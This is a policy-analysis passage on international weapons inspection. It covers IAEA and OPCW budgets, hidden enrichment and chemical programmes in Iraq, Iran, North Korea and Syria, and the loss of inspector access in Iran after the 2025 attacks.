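The IAEA (2025) reports conducting more than 3,000 verification activities a year. Dividing its days in the field in 2024 by that number gives an average of just under five days per activity, but activities range from a quick visit to a reactor to months at a reprocessing plant. Since 1985, the agency's largest funders have tried to keep its budget from growing faster than inflation. The agency has therefore moved staff from existing tasks to new ones, as when it assigned more than 250 people to verifying the 2015 agreement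 with Iran.

The OPCW spends far less time inspecting its most strictly controlled sites. Its 11 inspections of Schedule 1 facilities in 2024 took about 231 inspector-days, an average of about eight for each of the 28 facilities. That is close to Brookhaven's figure of nine for a power reactor and less than a hundredth of its figure for a large reprocessing plant. The two organisations may count days differently, but not by enough to explain the gap with the reprocessing plant.

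Schedule 1 sites took only about 11 percent of the OPCW's industry inspection time in 2024. Inspecting only those sites would cut inspection time by nearly 90 percent, but it would leave more than 5,000 larger or less sensitive plants without routine visits. Schedule 1 inspections take little time partly because the treaty's limits keep those plants small.

The OPCW's 2026 budget is €82.9 million, including €33.2 million for verification. That is about €158,000 for each of the 210 planned industry inspections, but the true cost per inspection is lower because the verification budget also covers other work, including checks on old and abandoned chemical weapons. If Schedule 1 visits again take about a tenth of the inspection time, they would account for €3 million to €4 million of the verification budget. At Brookhaven's rate, inspecting one large reprocessing plant would have cost about $7.5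 million a year in 1993 prices.

An extra inspection may cost much less than the average one. The OPCW's preliminary budget for 2027 adds 31 inspections but less than €1 million for verification, or about €31,000 per additional visit. Other budget changes could affect this figure, but it makes sense that an inspectorate has large fixed costs, because it needs trained people, equipment and laboratories whether it carries out 210 inspections or 241. A new body with only a few sites to inspect would also have to pay for much of this, and would spread the cost over fewer visits.

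When the total number of inspections is fixed, more visits to one kind of site mean fewer to another. The OPCW's plan for 2021 raised Schedule 2 inspections from 42 to 49 to deal with a backlog, and cut inspections at other chemical plants from 169 to 162. At the end of 2021, eight states had not been selected for any industry inspection in about eight years, mostly because they had only one or two of the less sensitive plants. Late payments add to the strain. In November 2025, 32 member states owed the OPCW money.

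### Costs that fall on operators and governments

An inspectorate's budget does not include much of the cost of inspection. Operators have to provide escorts, keep records in the required form and sometimes interrupt production. The largest expense in the cases described earlier was the $100 million clean-up at the Tokai MOX plant.

Governments also run their own systems for tracking nuclear material. In Japan, the Nuclear Material Control Center carries out safeguards inspections and analyses samples. It has 160 staff, including 30 qualified inspectors and 40 chemical analysts. Its annual budget is $30 million, close to what the OPCW spends on verification worldwide. The budget covers all the centre's work, but two of its three offices are at Tokai and Rokkasho, the sites of Japan's reprocessing plants.

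Sharing inspections with a regional body can make an international inspectorate look cheaper without reducing the total cost. France and the United Kingdom accounted for about 30 percent of the effort in the Brookhaven estimates, and Euratom was already inspecting their civil plants. Dougherty and colleagues suggested that the IAEA could audit Euratom's work there instead of repeating it. This might save the agency about 15 percent of its effort under the treaty, but Euratom's members would still be paying for the inspections.

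Dougherty and colleagues also considered letting the United States and Russia inspect each other, with the IAEA checking the results. If all eight states paired up, the agency might save about half of the treaty's extra cost. The states might prefer this, since fewer outsiders would see their sensitive plants. But Dougherty and colleagues recognised that other countries might not accept the findings, and might suspect Euratom of covering up for France or the United Kingdom.

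## Where did states hide production when the declared sites were watched?

Inspectors at a declared plant can catch cheating only at that plant, and a state that wants a weapon can also build a second plant in secret. Suppose inspectors have a 50 percent chance of detecting diversion at the declared plant and a 30 percent chance of finding the secret one. A state that cares only about avoiding detection will already prefer the secret plant. Raising the chance of detection at the declared plant to 95 percent would leave the risk at the secret plant at 30 percent.

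The choice is less simple if the secret plant costs more. Suppose the state values a successful weapons programme at 100 points, gets nothing if inspectors detect it, and must spend an extra 30 points to build in secret.

| Chance of detection at the declared plant | Chance of detection at the secret plant | Value of using the declared plant | Value of building in secret | Chance of detection on the better route |
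|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 50 | 40 | 50% |
| 95% | 30% | 5 | 40 | 30% |
| 95% | 60% | 5 | 10 | 60% |

Improving inspection only at the declared plant lowers the overall chance of detection from 50 to 30 percent, because the state switches to the secret route. It still helps, because the value of the state's best option falls from 50 points to 40. If the secret plant cost an extra 80 points, building it would have negative value, and the state would be left with the declared route, worth only 5 points. Verification that covers only a few sites therefore works best where a secret plant is very expensive or very easy to find.

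A secret plant is more likely to be discovered the longer it exists. If the risk of discovery is 30 percent each year, the plant has only a 17 percent chance of staying hidden for five years. Nobody can calculate the real risk from past cases, because any plants that are still hidden are missing from the record.

### Iraq's second programme

Iraq had promised not to build nuclear weapons, and the IAEA inspected its declared nuclear material, including highly enriched uranium fuel for two research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. According to the Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program*, Iraq also had a secret programme dating back to the early 1980s. Inspectors uncovered it only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the United Nations Security Council ordered Iraq to give them far wider access.

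In *An Overview of the IAEA Action Team Activities in Iraq*, Dillon and Baute, who led the team in turn, report that Iraq first declared that it had nothing relevant, then submitted a list of the facilities that the IAEA already knew about. In May 1991 inspectors found the declared reactor fuel apparently intact. The earlier checks on that fuel had worked, but they had not revealed the undeclared enrichment plants at Tarmiya and Sharqat.

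These plants used electromagnetic separation, in which magnets bend beams of uranium so that lighter and heavier atoms land in different places. Tarmiya was partly equipped, and Sharqat was still under construction. Together they could have made about 20 kg of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for one bomb of the type Iraq wanted. If Iraq had fed them uranium already enriched to 4 percent, their output could have more than tripled.

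Other governments gave the inspectors their first big lead, overhead images that pointed to an army barracks where Iraq was hiding equipment taken from Tarmiya. Guards refused to let the inspectors in, and a convoy tried to leave through a back entrance. The inspectors photographed the convoy while Iraqi personnel fired warning shots, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). In July 1991 Iraq admitted that it had worked on four methods of enrichment, but said all four were for peaceful purposes.

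In September, acting on more tips from governments, the team entered several buildings in Baghdad without warning and found trunks full of technical reports. Iraqi officials seized the papers and returned them the next morning with some missing. But team members had hidden a few documents in their clothes, including a progress report showing that Iraq planned to develop and make its bombs at a plant in Al Atheer.

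Even with this access, inspectors took another four years to establish where Iraq had based its centrifuge work. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the minister in charge of the programme, left the country. Iraq quickly invited the inspectors back and directed them to a store of documents at his chicken farm. It also admitted that the centrifuge project had been at Rashdiya, on the northern outskirts of Baghdad.

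The Rashdiya project was still small. Its one working centrifuge had a capacity of about 2 kg of separative work a year. Making 1 kg of weapons-usable uranium from natural uranium takes about 200 kg of separative work, so that machine alone would have needed about a century. A hidden programme may be hardest to find at this early stage, when there is no large plant to look for.

Most of the other development work took place at Tuwaitha itself. The IAEA had visited the centre for years, but before 1991 its routine inspections focused on declared nuclear material, so inspectors had little chance to see what was happening in other buildings.

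### Iran and North Korea

Iran worked on centrifuges in secret for about 18 years. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, revealed a large construction site at Natanz but described it as a plant for producing nuclear fuel. Later that year the Institute for Science and International Security used satellite images to identify the site as a probable enrichment plant. IAEA officials visited in February 2003. The reporting rule Iran then followed did not require it to describe a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so building Natanz in secret was not by itself a clear breach.

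Iran hid centrifuge tests at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran. It at first refused to let inspectors take samples there, and had renovated the building by the time it relented in August 2003. The inspectors still found particles of enriched uranium in their swipe samples, and in October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges there with undeclared uranium. Some of the highly enriched particles had probably arrived on imported parts, so they did not prove that Iran had made weapons-grade material.

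American, British and French intelligence agencies discovered the next plant, at Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom. Iran told the IAEA about it in September 2009, a few days before the three countries' leaders announced it. Iran said work had begun in 2007. The plant had room for about 3,000 centrifuges. First-generation machines would have given it a capacity of roughly 3 tonnes of separative work a year, far too little to fuel even one power reactor. The American government argued that this size made no sense for a peaceful programme.

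In North Korea, inspectors were the first to discover undeclared production, though it was of plutonium rather than enriched uranium. North Korea told the IAEA in 1992 that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but samples from its reprocessing plant showed that it had done so several times. In 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of two suspected waste sites, and North Korea refused. In 1994, under an agreement with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium facilities and let the IAEA monitor them.

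North Korea then pursued enrichment elsewhere. *The DPRK Enrichment Program* (McGoldrick, 2003) collected the clues that the American government and press had made public. In 1999, North Korea tried to buy frequency converters, which control the speed of centrifuge motors, from Japan. In 2000, it sought large quantities of high-grade aluminium and equipment for feeding and withdrawing uranium. American officials confronted North Korea in October 2002 and said afterwards that it had admitted having an enrichment programme.

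The Americans did not know where North Korea's enrichment plant was. Press reports named three suspected test sites, and one report described a planned plant of about 2,000 machines, each capable of about 1 kg of separative work a year. By the rule of thumb used for Iraq, such a plant would make only 10 kg of weapons-usable uranium a year. The CIA reportedly expected enough uranium for two or more bombs a year, which would have required more machines or better ones. Purchasing records had shown what North Korea was trying to do, but not how far it had got.

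In November 2010 North Korea showed a centrifuge hall at Yongbyon, its main nuclear site, to visiting Americans, including Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Hecker estimated that it held 2,000 centrifuges. His hosts said construction had started in April 2009, the month the country expelled the last inspectors. Outside analysts later used satellite images to identify another suspected enrichment plant at Kangson, near Pyongyang. In 2024 North Korea published photographs of a centrifuge hall that the IAEA considered consistent with the Kangson building, but no inspector has been inside.

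| Programme or plant | How long it stayed hidden | What first exposed it | What inspectors added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's electromagnetic plants | Several years, within a programme of about a decade | Access after the war and images from other governments | Documents showing that the purpose was weapons |
| Iraq's centrifuge site at Rashdiya | 1987 to 1995 | Hussein Kamel's departure | Details of the centrifuge and foreign help |
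| Natanz, Iran | One or two years of construction | An exiled opposition group | Evidence of undeclared tests at another site |
| Fordow, Iran | At least two years | Foreign intelligence agencies | The plant's layout and planned size |
| North Korea's early centrifuge work | Several years before 2002 | American intelligence, partly from purchases | Nothing, because they had no access to it |
| Yongbyon centrifuge hall, North Korea | About 19 months | North Korea showed it to visitors | Nothing, because they had already left |

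None of these enrichment sites was first exposed by routine inspection. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, similarly concludes that the older safeguards system focused on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Inspectors were much better at checking a state's account once someone had told them where to look. But governments choose which tips to pass on, and may withhold some to protect their sources.

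### Why centrifuge plants are easy to hide

The first large enrichment plants used gaseous diffusion, in which compressors force uranium gas through a porous barrier. The lighter gas passes through only slightly faster, so each stage enriches the uranium by a tiny amount. A plant needs thousands of stages, each with its own compressor, to reach weapons grade. The American wartime plant at Oak Ridge in Tennessee filled a U-shaped building about 800 metres long.

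A centrifuge separates far more at each stage than gaseous diffusion does, so a state can use a much smaller building. Producing 25 kg of weapons-usable uranium a year from natural uranium takes about 5 tonnes of separative work, one eight-hundredth of the capacity of the large commercial plant that the Princeton researchers studied. Hecker estimated that each centrifuge at Yongbyon does about 4 kg of separative work a year. At that rate, about 1,250 centrifuges would be enough.

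Diffusion uses about 2,500 kilowatt-hours of electricity for each kilogram of separative work, while a modern centrifuge uses about 50. Producing one bomb's worth of uranium a year therefore takes an average of about 1,400 kilowatts with diffusion and about 30 with modern centrifuges. Older centrifuges use several times more than modern ones, but still far less than diffusion. A diffusion plant also needs conspicuous power lines and cooling equipment.

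Centrifuge plants are hard to find by their emissions because they contain little gas at any one time and run at low pressure, so air tends to leak in instead of uranium leaking out. McGoldrick wrote that a centrifuge plant has no obvious features that satellites or other remote sensors could easily detect. A state can make the search harder by building underground, as Iran did at Fordow.

Inspecting declared plants can make hidden ones easier to detect. A state that diverted low-enriched uranium would start with most of the separative work already done, so its hidden plant could be about a quarter the size of one fed with natural uranium. If inspections prevent that diversion, the state has to build the larger plant and find its own supply of natural uranium, which gives investigators more to look for.

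### What the IAEA gained after Iraq

The IAEA began a reform programme called 93+2 after the discoveries in Iraq. Its Board of Governors approved the Model Additional Protocol in May 1997 (Rockwood, Mayhew and colleagues, 2019, *IAEA Safeguards: Staying Ahead of the Game*). States that accept the protocol must declare uranium mines, fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, factories that make centrifuge parts, and exports of specialised equipment. A state hiding a programme then has to keep it consistent with a much longer declaration. Inspectors can also ask to visit places where the state has declared no nuclear material.

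The Additional Protocol is voluntary, which limits its value against the states that cause the most concern. North Korea never accepted it. Iran applied it from 2003 to 2006 without ratifying it, then stopped and hid Fordow afterward. Argentina and Brazil have long declined to join, so staying out does not prove that a state is hiding something.

Environmental sampling away from declared plants let inspectors check a suspicious building even after its owner had emptied it. The Kalaye samples are its clearest success. But inspectors have to know which building to sample, and a state can remove more than the equipment. At Lavisan-Shian, a former military research site in Tehran, Iran demolished the buildings and took away soil before inspectors arrived in 2004. The inspectors' samples showed no sign of nuclear material, which could mean that there had never been any or that the clean-up had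 worked. The protocol also allows sampling across wide areas, but only once the Board approves the method, which it has not done.

Satellite images help inspectors find construction, choose where to go and notice when a state changes a site before a visit. The IAEA can buy them commercially, so it depends less on governments than it did in 1991. But the images cannot show what is under a roof or inside a mountain. At Fordow, for example, a tunnel entrance could have belonged to almost any military project.

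Trade data can expose a programme before it has a recognisable plant, as North Korea's purchases did. In October 2003 Germany and Italy stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which gave up its nuclear weapons programme two months later. Such evidence can also mislead. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq was buying aluminium tubes for centrifuges, while IAEA inspectors correctly judged that the tubes were for rockets.

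Baker reports no known major failures for the strongest version of IAEA safeguards, which combines a comprehensive agreement with an Additional Protocol. That record is encouraging but hard to interpret, because states planning to cheat are less likely to accept the protocol, and any plant that inspectors haven't found would be missing from the record. Iraq may be a better test, since inspectors there had more power than the protocol gives them. They uncovered most of the programme within months but could not locate the centrifuge work until a minister left the country.

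### Syria's incomplete declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack in Ghouta, near Damascus, killed an estimated 1,400 people. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) records that inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria declared. Other countries destroyed all the declared chemicals that left Syria in 2014. Yet Syria attacked civilians with sarin again at Khan Shaykhun in 2017, according to the Arms Control Association's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*. Syria must have kept some of its sarin or made more.

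OPCW staff had recognised early that Syria's declaration was wrong. From 2014 they recorded 26 unresolved issues, some involving large quantities of warfare agents that Syria might not have declared. By October 2024 Syria had amended its declaration 20 times, according to the Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR). Only seven of the 26 issues have been resolved. Inspectors could show that Syria's account contradicted itself, but they could not find what was missing while the government controlled the sites, the documents and the witnesses.

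After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, Syria's new authorities let inspectors in from March 2025 and later handed over tens of thousands of pages of documents. Syria had declared 26 locations linked to chemical weapons, but the OPCW now has information about more than 100 others. By May 2026 its teams had visited more than 20 locations and judged that Syria may have been required to declare at least four of them. Samples from corroded, buried barrels contained two chemical warfare agents.

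In May 2026 inspectors in Syria found dozens of undeclared chemical munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets. Some of the rockets were the type used at Ghouta, according to UN News' *Syria: Discovered Undeclared Chemical Weapons*. The OPCW confirmed in August that Syria had destroyed 42 of the bombs, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reported. In early November a team also identified equipment that had probably been used in making or using chemical weapons, according to Syria's state news agency, SANA.

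Evidence can disappear even when a government is cooperating. In August 2025, experts from Syria's old chemical weapons programme told inspectors about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The OPCW and Syria postponed a visit because the area was unsafe, and when the team arrived on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syria said they had been removed on 24 December and reportedly destroyed by a local scrapyard (OPCW, *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council*, 2026). Inspectors saw parts at the scrapyard that may have come from the cylinders, and Syria opened an investigation.

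Russia, Assad's former ally, has questioned how quickly the OPCW seemed to assign blame for the finds. The search is far from complete, and inspectors have so far described mostly old weapons, chemicals and documents. These are better evidence of a hidden stockpile than of factories that kept working after 2013.

### Nerve agents attributed to Russia

Russia declared the world's largest chemical arsenal, about 40,000 tonnes, and the OPCW confirmed in September 2017 that Russia had destroyed all of it. Less than six months later, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Britain identified the poison as a nerve agent from the Novichok group, which Soviet scientists had developed, and the OPCW confirmed the identification. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied any involvement. The OPCW did not say who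 had made the poison.

In August 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight in Siberia. German specialists identified another Novichok agent in his samples, and the OPCW's tests supported that finding. Russia again denied responsibility and disputed the evidence. Schedule 1 had included some Novichok agents since that June, but not the one found in Navalny's samples. Using it as a weapon was still illegal, because the convention bans the use of any toxic chemical to kill or harm people.

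Navalny died in a Russian prison in 2024. Two years later, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom announced that samples from his body contained epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog. The OPCW's Director-General noted that epibatidine is more toxic than the nerve agent VX and that laboratories have been able to make it since the 1990s. Russia denies killing him.

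If these attributions are correct, inspecting declared Schedule 1 plants did not prevent the attacks. An assassination takes so little poison that a state could make it in an ordinary laboratory or keep some back from an old programme. Even a perfect material balance at Russia's declared facility would not have revealed either.

### Why nobody has requested a challenge inspection

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that suspects a hidden chemical site in another member state can request a challenge inspection, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997.

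This still appeared to be true in 2026. The OPCW was dealing with Syria under special decisions and helping Ukraine through technical visits that Ukraine had requested. Governments were exchanging questions and answers about alleged chemical attacks in Sudan under the article of the convention that also provides for challenge inspections. The Director-General said in March that he had received no sufficiently substantiated request for further action and that his staff had no authority to act on their own.

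The state making the accusation bears most of the risk. It may have to reveal secret intelligence to show why it suspects a particular building. If inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim to have been cleared, and it may respond by requesting an inspection of one of the accuser's sensitive military sites. A government confident in its evidence can impose sanctions or publish its accusation without taking these risks.

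The inspection may also come too late. After the inspectors reach the country, the accused state can take up to 108 hours to let them into the area named in the request, and can then insist on managed access. A laboratory could dispose of a few grams of nerve agent in an afternoon, though inspectors might still find traces. A centrifuge hall would be hard to empty even in four and a half days.

The threat of a challenge inspection may deter cheating even if nobody requests one, but the threat weakens each time a government makes a serious accusation and chooses another procedure. The IAEA has an advantage because it can ask for a special inspection without waiting for a state to do so. It has rarely used the power, and North Korea's refusal in 1993 showed that the agency cannot force its way in.

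### Did inspection push the cheating elsewhere?

North Korea best supports the argument that watching a few sites moves cheating to other sites. It froze its plutonium plants under inspection in 1994 and, by McGoldrick's account, began a serious centrifuge effort in the late 1990s. But he says its interest in enrichment may go back to the late 1980s, before the freeze, so the freeze may have made enrichment more attractive without being the original reason for that interest.

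Iraq and Iran fit the argument less well, because neither had a declared enrichment plant to misuse when it began its secret work. Iraq's declared fuel contained enough uranium for only one or two bombs, so it would have needed another source to build an arsenal even without inspections. Israel's 1981 bombing of the declared Osirak reactor also gave Iraq a reason for secrecy unrelated to inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union also built separate military plants, starting before any international inspectorate existed.

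The chemical cases also do not show a state moving production out of an inspected Schedule 1 plant. Syria built its arsenal before it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Soviet scientists developed the Novichok agents before the convention existed.

Iraq's behaviour in 1990 nevertheless suggests that inspecting declared material affected its choices. For most of a decade it left its safeguarded fuel alone and spent more than $3 billion on a slower programme. It started a crash programme to turn that fuel into a bomb only after invading Kuwait, when it already faced sanctions and a likely war. The Washington Institute estimated that the crash programme would have taken until at least 1991, while the slower programme would probably have produced a small arsenal by the mid-1990s if Iraq had not invaded. Safeguards on the fuel may have helped delay an Iraqi bomb by several years, but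 the IAEA could make little use of that time because it was not yet looking for hidden plants.

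## What happens when inspectors lose access to the declared plants?

A state can escape inspection by barring inspectors from its declared plants, without hiding any. When most of the assurance comes from a few plants, losing access to them removes most of that assurance, even if inspectors can still visit every other site in the country.

Israel and the United States bombed some of Iran's 22 declared nuclear facilities in June 2025. That autumn, Iran kept IAEA inspectors out of the seven damaged facilities that had held nuclear material, including the three enrichment plants that had been operating before the attacks. It let them back into several undamaged facilities, including the Bushehr power station and a research reactor in Tehran. Inspectors could therefore check reactor fuel, but not the uranium that Iran had enriched almost to weapons grade.

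### What the 2015 deal let inspectors see

For a few years, inspectors had seen more in Iran than in almost any other country. In July 2015, Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The agreement took effect on 16 January 2016.

| What the deal covered | Limit or duty | How the IAEA checked it |
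|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | 3.67 percent for 15 years | Online enrichment monitors and samples |
| Stock of enriched uranium | 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride for 15 years | Measurements and seals |
| Working centrifuges | 5,060 first-generation machines at Natanz for ten years | Access every day if inspectors asked for it |
| Spare centrifuges | In storage, for use only as replacements | Seals and cameras |
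| Centrifuge rotors and bellows | Declared stocks and production for 20 years | Cameras in the workshops |
| Uranium from mines | Declared production for 25 years | Continuous monitoring |

Daily access far exceeded the four to 14 unannounced visits a year that a commercial enrichment plant normally receives. The cameras in the workshops were an even bigger change, because they helped inspectors count rotors, the cylinders that spin inside a centrifuge, and bellows, the flexible joints in some rotors. A state can't fill a secret centrifuge hall without these parts, so counting them could give inspectors some assurance about plants they had never seen.

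Most of the more than 250 staff in the IAEA's office for this work came from other parts of its safeguards department, which did not permanently replace them. In 2025 the IAEA put the cost of verifying the deal and applying Iran's Additional Protocol at €10.4 million a year, of which voluntary contributions covered €4.6 million. That is only about €42,000 for each of 250 people, so the figure probably excludes much of the staff cost. By then Iran had also ended most of the extra monitoring.

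### How Iran reduced access

The United States withdrew from the deal on 8 May 2018 and restored its sanctions, although the IAEA had reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran waited about a year before exceeding the limit on its uranium stock in July 2019, and it resumed enrichment at Fordow that November. Inspectors could report each step because Iran had not yet restricted their access.

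That changed on 23 February 2021, when Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the deal's extra monitoring. It also stopped giving early notice of new plants. In April it began enriching uranium to 60 percent. Under a temporary arrangement, the IAEA's cameras kept recording in the centrifuge workshops, but Iran held the recordings and would hand them over only if the deal was restored.

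The arrangement soon had problems because inspectors needed access to the cameras to service them. In September 2021 Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, told the Board of Governors that Iran was not responding to requests for access to the equipment. According to Crisis Group, he said the agency's confidence in its monitoring "had recently significantly further declined". In June 2022 the Board criticised Iran for failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites, and Iran removed 27 cameras. The parties never restored the deal, and the IAEA did not receive the recordings.

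Inspectors still had their ordinary rights at the declared plants. Before June 2025 they inspected sites in Iran almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. They therefore knew a lot about Iran's uranium but much less about its centrifuges. They could count the machines in the declared halls, but did not know how many more Iran had built since 2021.

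### Access since the attacks

| Date | Event | Where inspectors could go afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 13 June 2025 | Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States joined on 22 June | Nowhere, and the IAEA withdrew all its inspectors |
| 9 September 2025 | Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections | Some undamaged facilities |
| 20 November 2025 | The Board demanded information on Iran's uranium, and Iran ended the Cairo agreement | No damaged facility |
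| 28 February 2026 | Israel and the United States attacked Iran again | Nowhere |
| 1–3 June 2026 | Inspectors visited Bushehr | Bushehr only |
| 9 September 2026 | The Board voted to report Iran to the UN Security Council | Bushehr only |

Bushehr is a poor substitute for the other sites. It runs on Russian uranium enriched to about 4.5 percent, and the plant has no equipment to enrich that uranium further.

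The last estimate of Iran's uranium dates from the day of the first attack. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), a report to the Board in June, gives a total of 9,040.5 kg of uranium in the form of uranium hexafluoride. Of this, 440.9 kg was enriched to up to 60 percent. At that level it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities (SQ). Inspectors should check such material every month, but by November 2026 they had been unable to do so for 17 months.

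Satellite images have helped a little. In February 2026 the IAEA noticed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex near Isfahan where Iran had stored some of its most highly enriched uranium. The images could not show whether the vehicles were moving uranium, clearing rubble or doing something else. The IAEA asked to visit, and Iran refused, citing the attacks.

Inspectors know even less about Iran's fourth enrichment plant, also near Isfahan. Iran declared it shortly before the June 2025 attacks and agreed to a visit, which the IAEA had to cancel when the bombing began. Iran later said the plant had been attacked, but inspectors cannot check this because they do not know exactly where it is. In February 2026 the IAEA offered, without success, to examine the plant's design information in Tehran instead of at the site.

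In October 2026 Grossi told the Security Council that remote monitoring had found no sign of Iran repairing or rebuilding the bombed facilities. Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites* also reports his warning that nothing could replace access. The monitoring gives some reassurance about the large plants, because satellites can watch their roofs and tunnel entrances, but much less about a small workshop elsewhere.

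The deadlock continued into late November. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Ten days later Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear programme, said the IAEA could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the attacks.

### Why inspectors cannot fully repair a gap

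Inspectors can still rely on measurements they made months earlier as long as the record from seals and cameras has no gap. They call this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge." In November 2025 the IAEA reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge of the uranium at Iran's damaged facilities.

If inspectors return, they can measure whatever uranium Iran shows them. If they found 90 percent of the uranium enriched to 60 percent, the missing tenth would be about 44 kg, enough for one bomb after further enrichment. Iran might say that the bombing had destroyed it or buried it in a collapsed tunnel. That could be true, and inspectors might have to dig through contaminated rubble to find out.

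Even the starting figure is partly an estimate. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg before the attacks, and calculated the other 8 kg from the plants' past operation. The 8 kg is well below one SQ, but it shows that the accounts can contain some uncertainty even when inspectors visit almost every day.

Finding all 440.9 kg would account for that stock, but it would not rule out a hidden plant that had enriched other uranium while inspectors lacked access. Inspectors could look for traces, compare purchase records and interview staff, but they would be reconstructing activity they had once been able to monitor. Iran could also have prepared its records for their return.

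The gap in the centrifuge record is worse because inspectors have no recent total to check against. They have had no access to the workshops since February 2021. If Iran showed them 5,000 stored machines, they could count them but could not establish that Iran had never made another 1,000. Before the 2025 attacks, the IAEA had concluded that it could not restore continuity of knowledge of Iran's centrifuge production.

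The two gaps together are more serious than either alone. Uranium enriched to 60 percent has already had almost all the separative work needed to make it weapons-grade. In an idealised calculation that leaves waste at 20 percent, making one SQ of weapons-grade uranium from it takes only about 60 kg of separative work, compared with about 5,000 kg from natural uranium. Around 180 centrifuges of the capacity Hecker estimated for North Korea's machines could do this in a month. Starting the plant would take extra time, but it could fit in a small hall, and inspectors currently don't know where the uranium or any spare centrifuges are.

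### North Korea's open exit

North Korea ended inspection much more abruptly. After the confrontation over its enrichment programme in October 2002, the United States and its partners stopped the fuel oil deliveries they had promised in the 1994 agreement. In December North Korea broke the IAEA's seals at Yongbyon, disabled its cameras and ordered the inspectors to leave, which they did by the end of the year. On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it was withdrawing from the NPT.

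The inspectors had been monitoring about 8,000 used fuel rods, which contained an estimated 25 to 30 kg of plutonium, or between three and four SQ. After they left, North Korea could reprocess the rods unobserved, and later in 2003 it said it had finished. It tested its first bomb in October 2006.

The IAEA knew within days that North Korea had broken the seals. Its Board reported the country to the Security Council in February 2003, but the council imposed no sanctions on North Korea for expelling inspectors. Inspectors returned in 2007 to monitor another shutdown at Yongbyon, and North Korea expelled them again in April 2009.

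A state that openly leaves the NPT at least sends a clear signal. Iran has instead stayed in the treaty and allowed visits to Bushehr, and it says it would accept inspections as part of a wider agreement. Other governments therefore find it harder to agree on whether Iran is preparing to build a weapon, bargaining for sanctions relief or protecting its remaining sites from attack.

### How much time a warning gives

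A warning of breakout is useful only if governments have time to act. In Iran's case, that time shrank, according to published estimates of how soon the country could make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb.

| Date | Published estimate | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 2015 deal | Two to three months | US government |
| While the deal's limits applied | About a year | US government |
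| July 2024 | One or two weeks | US Secretary of State Antony Blinken |
| June 2025 | Two to three days at Fordow | Institute for Science and International Security |

Turning the uranium into a working weapon would take longer, perhaps many months. But a state could do that work in small buildings away from the enrichment plant, so enrichment would be the last stage that inspectors were well placed to see.

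The deal's limits on stocks and centrifuges were therefore as important to verification as the cameras. With a year's margin, governments could wait for a laboratory result, question Iran and still have months to respond. If the margin were only a few days, even daily visits might leave them just enough time to choose between military action and accepting the outcome.

Breakout estimates also depend on inspection, because analysts need to know how much uranium a state has, how enriched it is and how many centrifuges are available. After June 2025 they lost reliable figures for all three in Iran. Iran's breakout time may now be much longer because of the damage, but nobody outside Iran can calculate it with confidence.

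The formal response has been slow. On 12 June 2025, the Board found that Iran was violating its safeguards agreement because it had failed to explain nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites. The Board did not send the case to the Security Council until September 2026, when it voted to do so by 23 to three, with eight abstentions. China and Russia voted against and can veto action in the council, so a strong response is unlikely, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

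After the Board reported Iran in 2006, the Security Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium and imposed several rounds of sanctions when it refused. Iran still kept adding centrifuges for years before it accepted limits. Even when the major powers agreed, pressure took far longer to work than a plant can take to enrich uranium.

### Do declared plants become targets?

If a country has only a few enrichment plants, an attacker has few targets to hit. In June 2025, Israel and the United States disabled all three of Iran's working plants in only twelve days.

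Iran says that inspection helped make the attacks possible, and accuses Israel and the United States of using the inspectors' authority as cover. Israel's first attack came a day after the IAEA Board's finding in June 2025, and The Business Times notes that military action also followed IAEA findings in 2026. The timing does not prove that the findings caused the attacks, which must have taken much longer to plan. The attackers also did not need inspectors to find Natanz and Fordow, because others had exposed both sites first.

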